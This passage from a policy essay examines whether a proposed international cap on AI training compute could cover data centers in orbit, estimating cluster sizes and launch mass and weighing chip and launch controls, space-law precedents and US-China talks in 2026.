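For 1,000 chips, that gives 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. For 16 chips, it gives 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or almost two years. A developer with the permitted 16 chips could break the rule, but so slowly that inspectors or informers would probably expose the effort, or better methods elsewhere would overtake it, before it finished.

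The same arithmetic gives the mass a state would have to launch. An H100 in a data center needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the other equipment. The table combines this with Turyshev's figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Electricity | Weight in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 723 days | 16 kW | 0.6 tonnes |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 100 kW | 4 tonnes |
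| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 1 MW | 40 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 10 MW | 400 tonnes |

A cluster able to break the cap in 12 days would fit on a single New Glenn and would not need Starship. SpaceX's lead matters for orbital computing as a business, but a government that wanted one forbidden training run would not need to make a profit. The weight estimates are rough because nobody has flown a 1 MW satellite, and they are probably too high for newer chips, which do more work per watt. If the operator spread the chips over ten smaller satellites, slow links between them could make the run take far longer than 12 days.

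Orbit would also be a poor place to hide a violation of a compute cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, so a 1 MW cluster could sit unnoticed in an ordinary building. The same cluster in orbit would need more than 5,600 square meters of solar panels, by Turyshev's figures, and other governments would see both the launch and the satellite. The size of the panels would set an upper limit on the computing but would not show how the satellite was using the electricity. A party to the agreement that wanted to cheat would do better on the ground, and the harder problem is a state that never joined and computes in orbit openly.

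### What the draft would mean for satellites

Scher and colleagues do not discuss computing in orbit, the Moon Agreement or the Artemis Accords. They take most of their precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and they cite the Outer Space Treaty only for its amendment clause and its year's notice of withdrawal. Any lesson from lunar law for a compute cap is therefore an inference from the two histories.

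How the draft would apply to satellites must also be inferred. Each party must control chip clusters within its "jurisdiction", and under the Outer Space Treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. The draft would therefore cover an American satellite with more than 16 H100s. Satellites with fewer chips could be covered together, because the draft counts chips connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second as one cluster. The lasers already in use between satellites can exceed that speed.

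But Article V requires facilities that inspectors can visit, such as a site within 12 hours of an international airport. A satellite could not meet this requirement. Monitoring it remotely would require tamper-proof chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors have to confirm that they stay off. Read literally, the draft would forbid every party to operate a data center in orbit, even one that only ran existing models.

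This effect was probably unintended, and American negotiators would want to protect companies with large plans. One possible compromise builds on a measure already in the draft, under which inspectors could slow the links between chips so that the chips could answer requests but not train a large model together. Links between satellites some distance apart are already slow, so a rule for orbit could limit the number of chips on each satellite and the speed of its links. Inspectors could check both before launch, but they would also need a way to stop the operator from changing the link speed later by software.

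Other proposals appear to share this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, including Scher's, into categories such as inspections, export controls and tracking of chip production. None of their categories covers rocket launches or computing in orbit. A proposal could still mention orbit in a detail their tables omit, but orbit is evidently not a standard concern in this field.

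Enforcement against a state outside the agreement would be harder in orbit too. Under Article XII of the draft, parties may sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort. Unlike an airstrike on a data center, a missile strike on a satellite leaves debris that endangers other satellites, including the attacker's. Forethought adds that an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs only a few million to replace.

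### Stopping the chips before launch

Nobody could stop the United States or the Soviet Union from mining the Moon by withholding something they needed, but orbital computing depends on chips that very few companies can make and on rockets that launch from a few known places. If governments controlled either the chips or the launches, they would not have to inspect satellites to enforce a compute cap, and the lunar record would seem less discouraging.

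The case for controlling chips is strong. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, produce the special memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The governments concerned could track each new chip or, as a last resort, halt production. Scher's draft would also require owners to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, including to a launch site.

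Launch controls could work even faster. The FAA's limit of 145 Starship launches a year allows only about 0.5 GW of orbital computing. If Forethought is right about SpaceX's lead, a condition in American licenses could govern nearly all large-scale computing in orbit into the early 2030s, without a treaty. But executive orders of August and December 2025 told agencies to speed up launch licensing, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that the launch limit will not hold back orbital computing.

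Both kinds of control have a gap for China. Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips, and they estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. Controls on new production also don't cover the many chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. China launches its own rockets and could put a 1,000-chip cluster in orbit long before Long March 9 flies.

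Control on the ground therefore weakens the lunar lesson for most countries, but not for the two that matter most, the United States and China. A country without advanced chips or rockets could not become a haven for orbital computing unless a capable power supplied it. The seventeen parties to the Moon Agreement never had that kind of control over any country. But the United States could not reliably stop China from computing in orbit, and China could not stop the United States, so a limit on the two still needs their consent.

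### What governments had agreed by October 2026

The United States and China began to talk about advanced AI in September 2026, though not about a cap. On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

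A channel for incidents resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues sketched. It also resembles how Washington and Moscow first approached weapons in orbit, with private talks and a loose commitment. But by October 1963 the two governments had agreed on what they would give up, whereas in 2026 they had agreed only to keep talking.

On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Like the Artemis Accords, it creates no legal duty, but its promises come from companies, so no other government has a stake in whether they keep them. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according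 to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

These steps do not suggest that the United States is close to accepting a limit. The Associated Press reported that on the day he signed the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### Three ways to begin

Governments that wanted a cap could start with a deal between the United States and China, an agreement among a group of states led by the United States, or a treaty open to all states. The history of space law is relevant to each option, though the lunar negotiators were not thinking about computing.

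Scher and colleagues favor binding the United States and China first, and the best precedent for this order is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so each government would want the other bound before it gave anything up. If the two agreed, they could refuse chips to everyone else, much as the ozone treaty's parties refused to trade the chemicals with countries outside it. They would have to do so quickly, because Scher and colleagues think developers in a third country could catch up within a couple of years.

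In 1963 neither superpower had much use for bombs in orbit, but the United States and China both now want more AI computing. The United States leads in orbit, so a limit there would constrain it more than it would constrain China, at least until China has a comparable rocket. For that reason, China might insist on an orbital limit and the United States might resist one. A deal that covered only the ground would be easier to reach, but each side would then have to watch the other's launches and wonder when computing in orbit would make the deal worthless.

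**A group led by the United States** would be the quickest to set up, because Washington could write a short political commitment, as it did with the Artemis Accords, and avoid a Senate vote. The companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and all but Taiwan have signed the Accords. Taiwan is not a UN member, but Scher and colleagues note that it accepts international inspection of its nuclear sites without belonging to the nuclear treaty, and they suggest the same arrangement for its chip factories.

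The resemblance to the Accords is also a reason for doubt. Most signatories of the Accords gave up nothing, while a cap at 10^24 FLOP would block the work of the leading American AI companies. If China stayed out, as it has with the much less demanding Accords, the American government would have to hold back its own companies while China continued. On the six-month estimate, it could not do so for long. A group of this kind could restrict chip sales to outsiders, but that would restrain other countries rather than its members. It could also agree on rules for licensing orbital data centers while SpaceX still has its lead, and offer those rules to China later.

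A treaty joined by all states would have the most legitimacy and would leave companies no country where they could escape the cap. Every state could help by refusing to register satellites that break it. But if governments negotiated the orbital part in COPUOS, any member could block it. If the General Assembly adopted a text by vote, states with few chips could bring it into force while those with many stayed out, as the launch states did with the Moon Agreement. The landmine ban does much good even though the countries with the largest armies have not joined, because its benefits are largely local, whereas a country that limits its own AI training gets no protection from what others train.

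The wording of the entry-into-force condition could reduce this risk. A compute treaty could require ratification by states that together hold a large share of the world's AI chips, much as the Montreal Protocol required ratification by states that accounted for a minimum share of world consumption of the substances it controls. The treaty could not then take effect without the United States, or without China if the required share were high enough. Unlike a list of required states such as the test ban's, this condition would not give a veto to every state with a rocket or a chip factory. Negotiators would first need a trusted count of the chips, and millions of them still have no confirmed owner.

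All three routes depend sooner or later on an agreement between the United States and China. A universal treaty with such a condition could not take effect until both countries were ready, and a group led by the United States could withhold chips from outsiders but not limit China. The early American lead in launches might help to produce an agreement, because Washington could offer to limit orbital computing while Beijing still values that offer.
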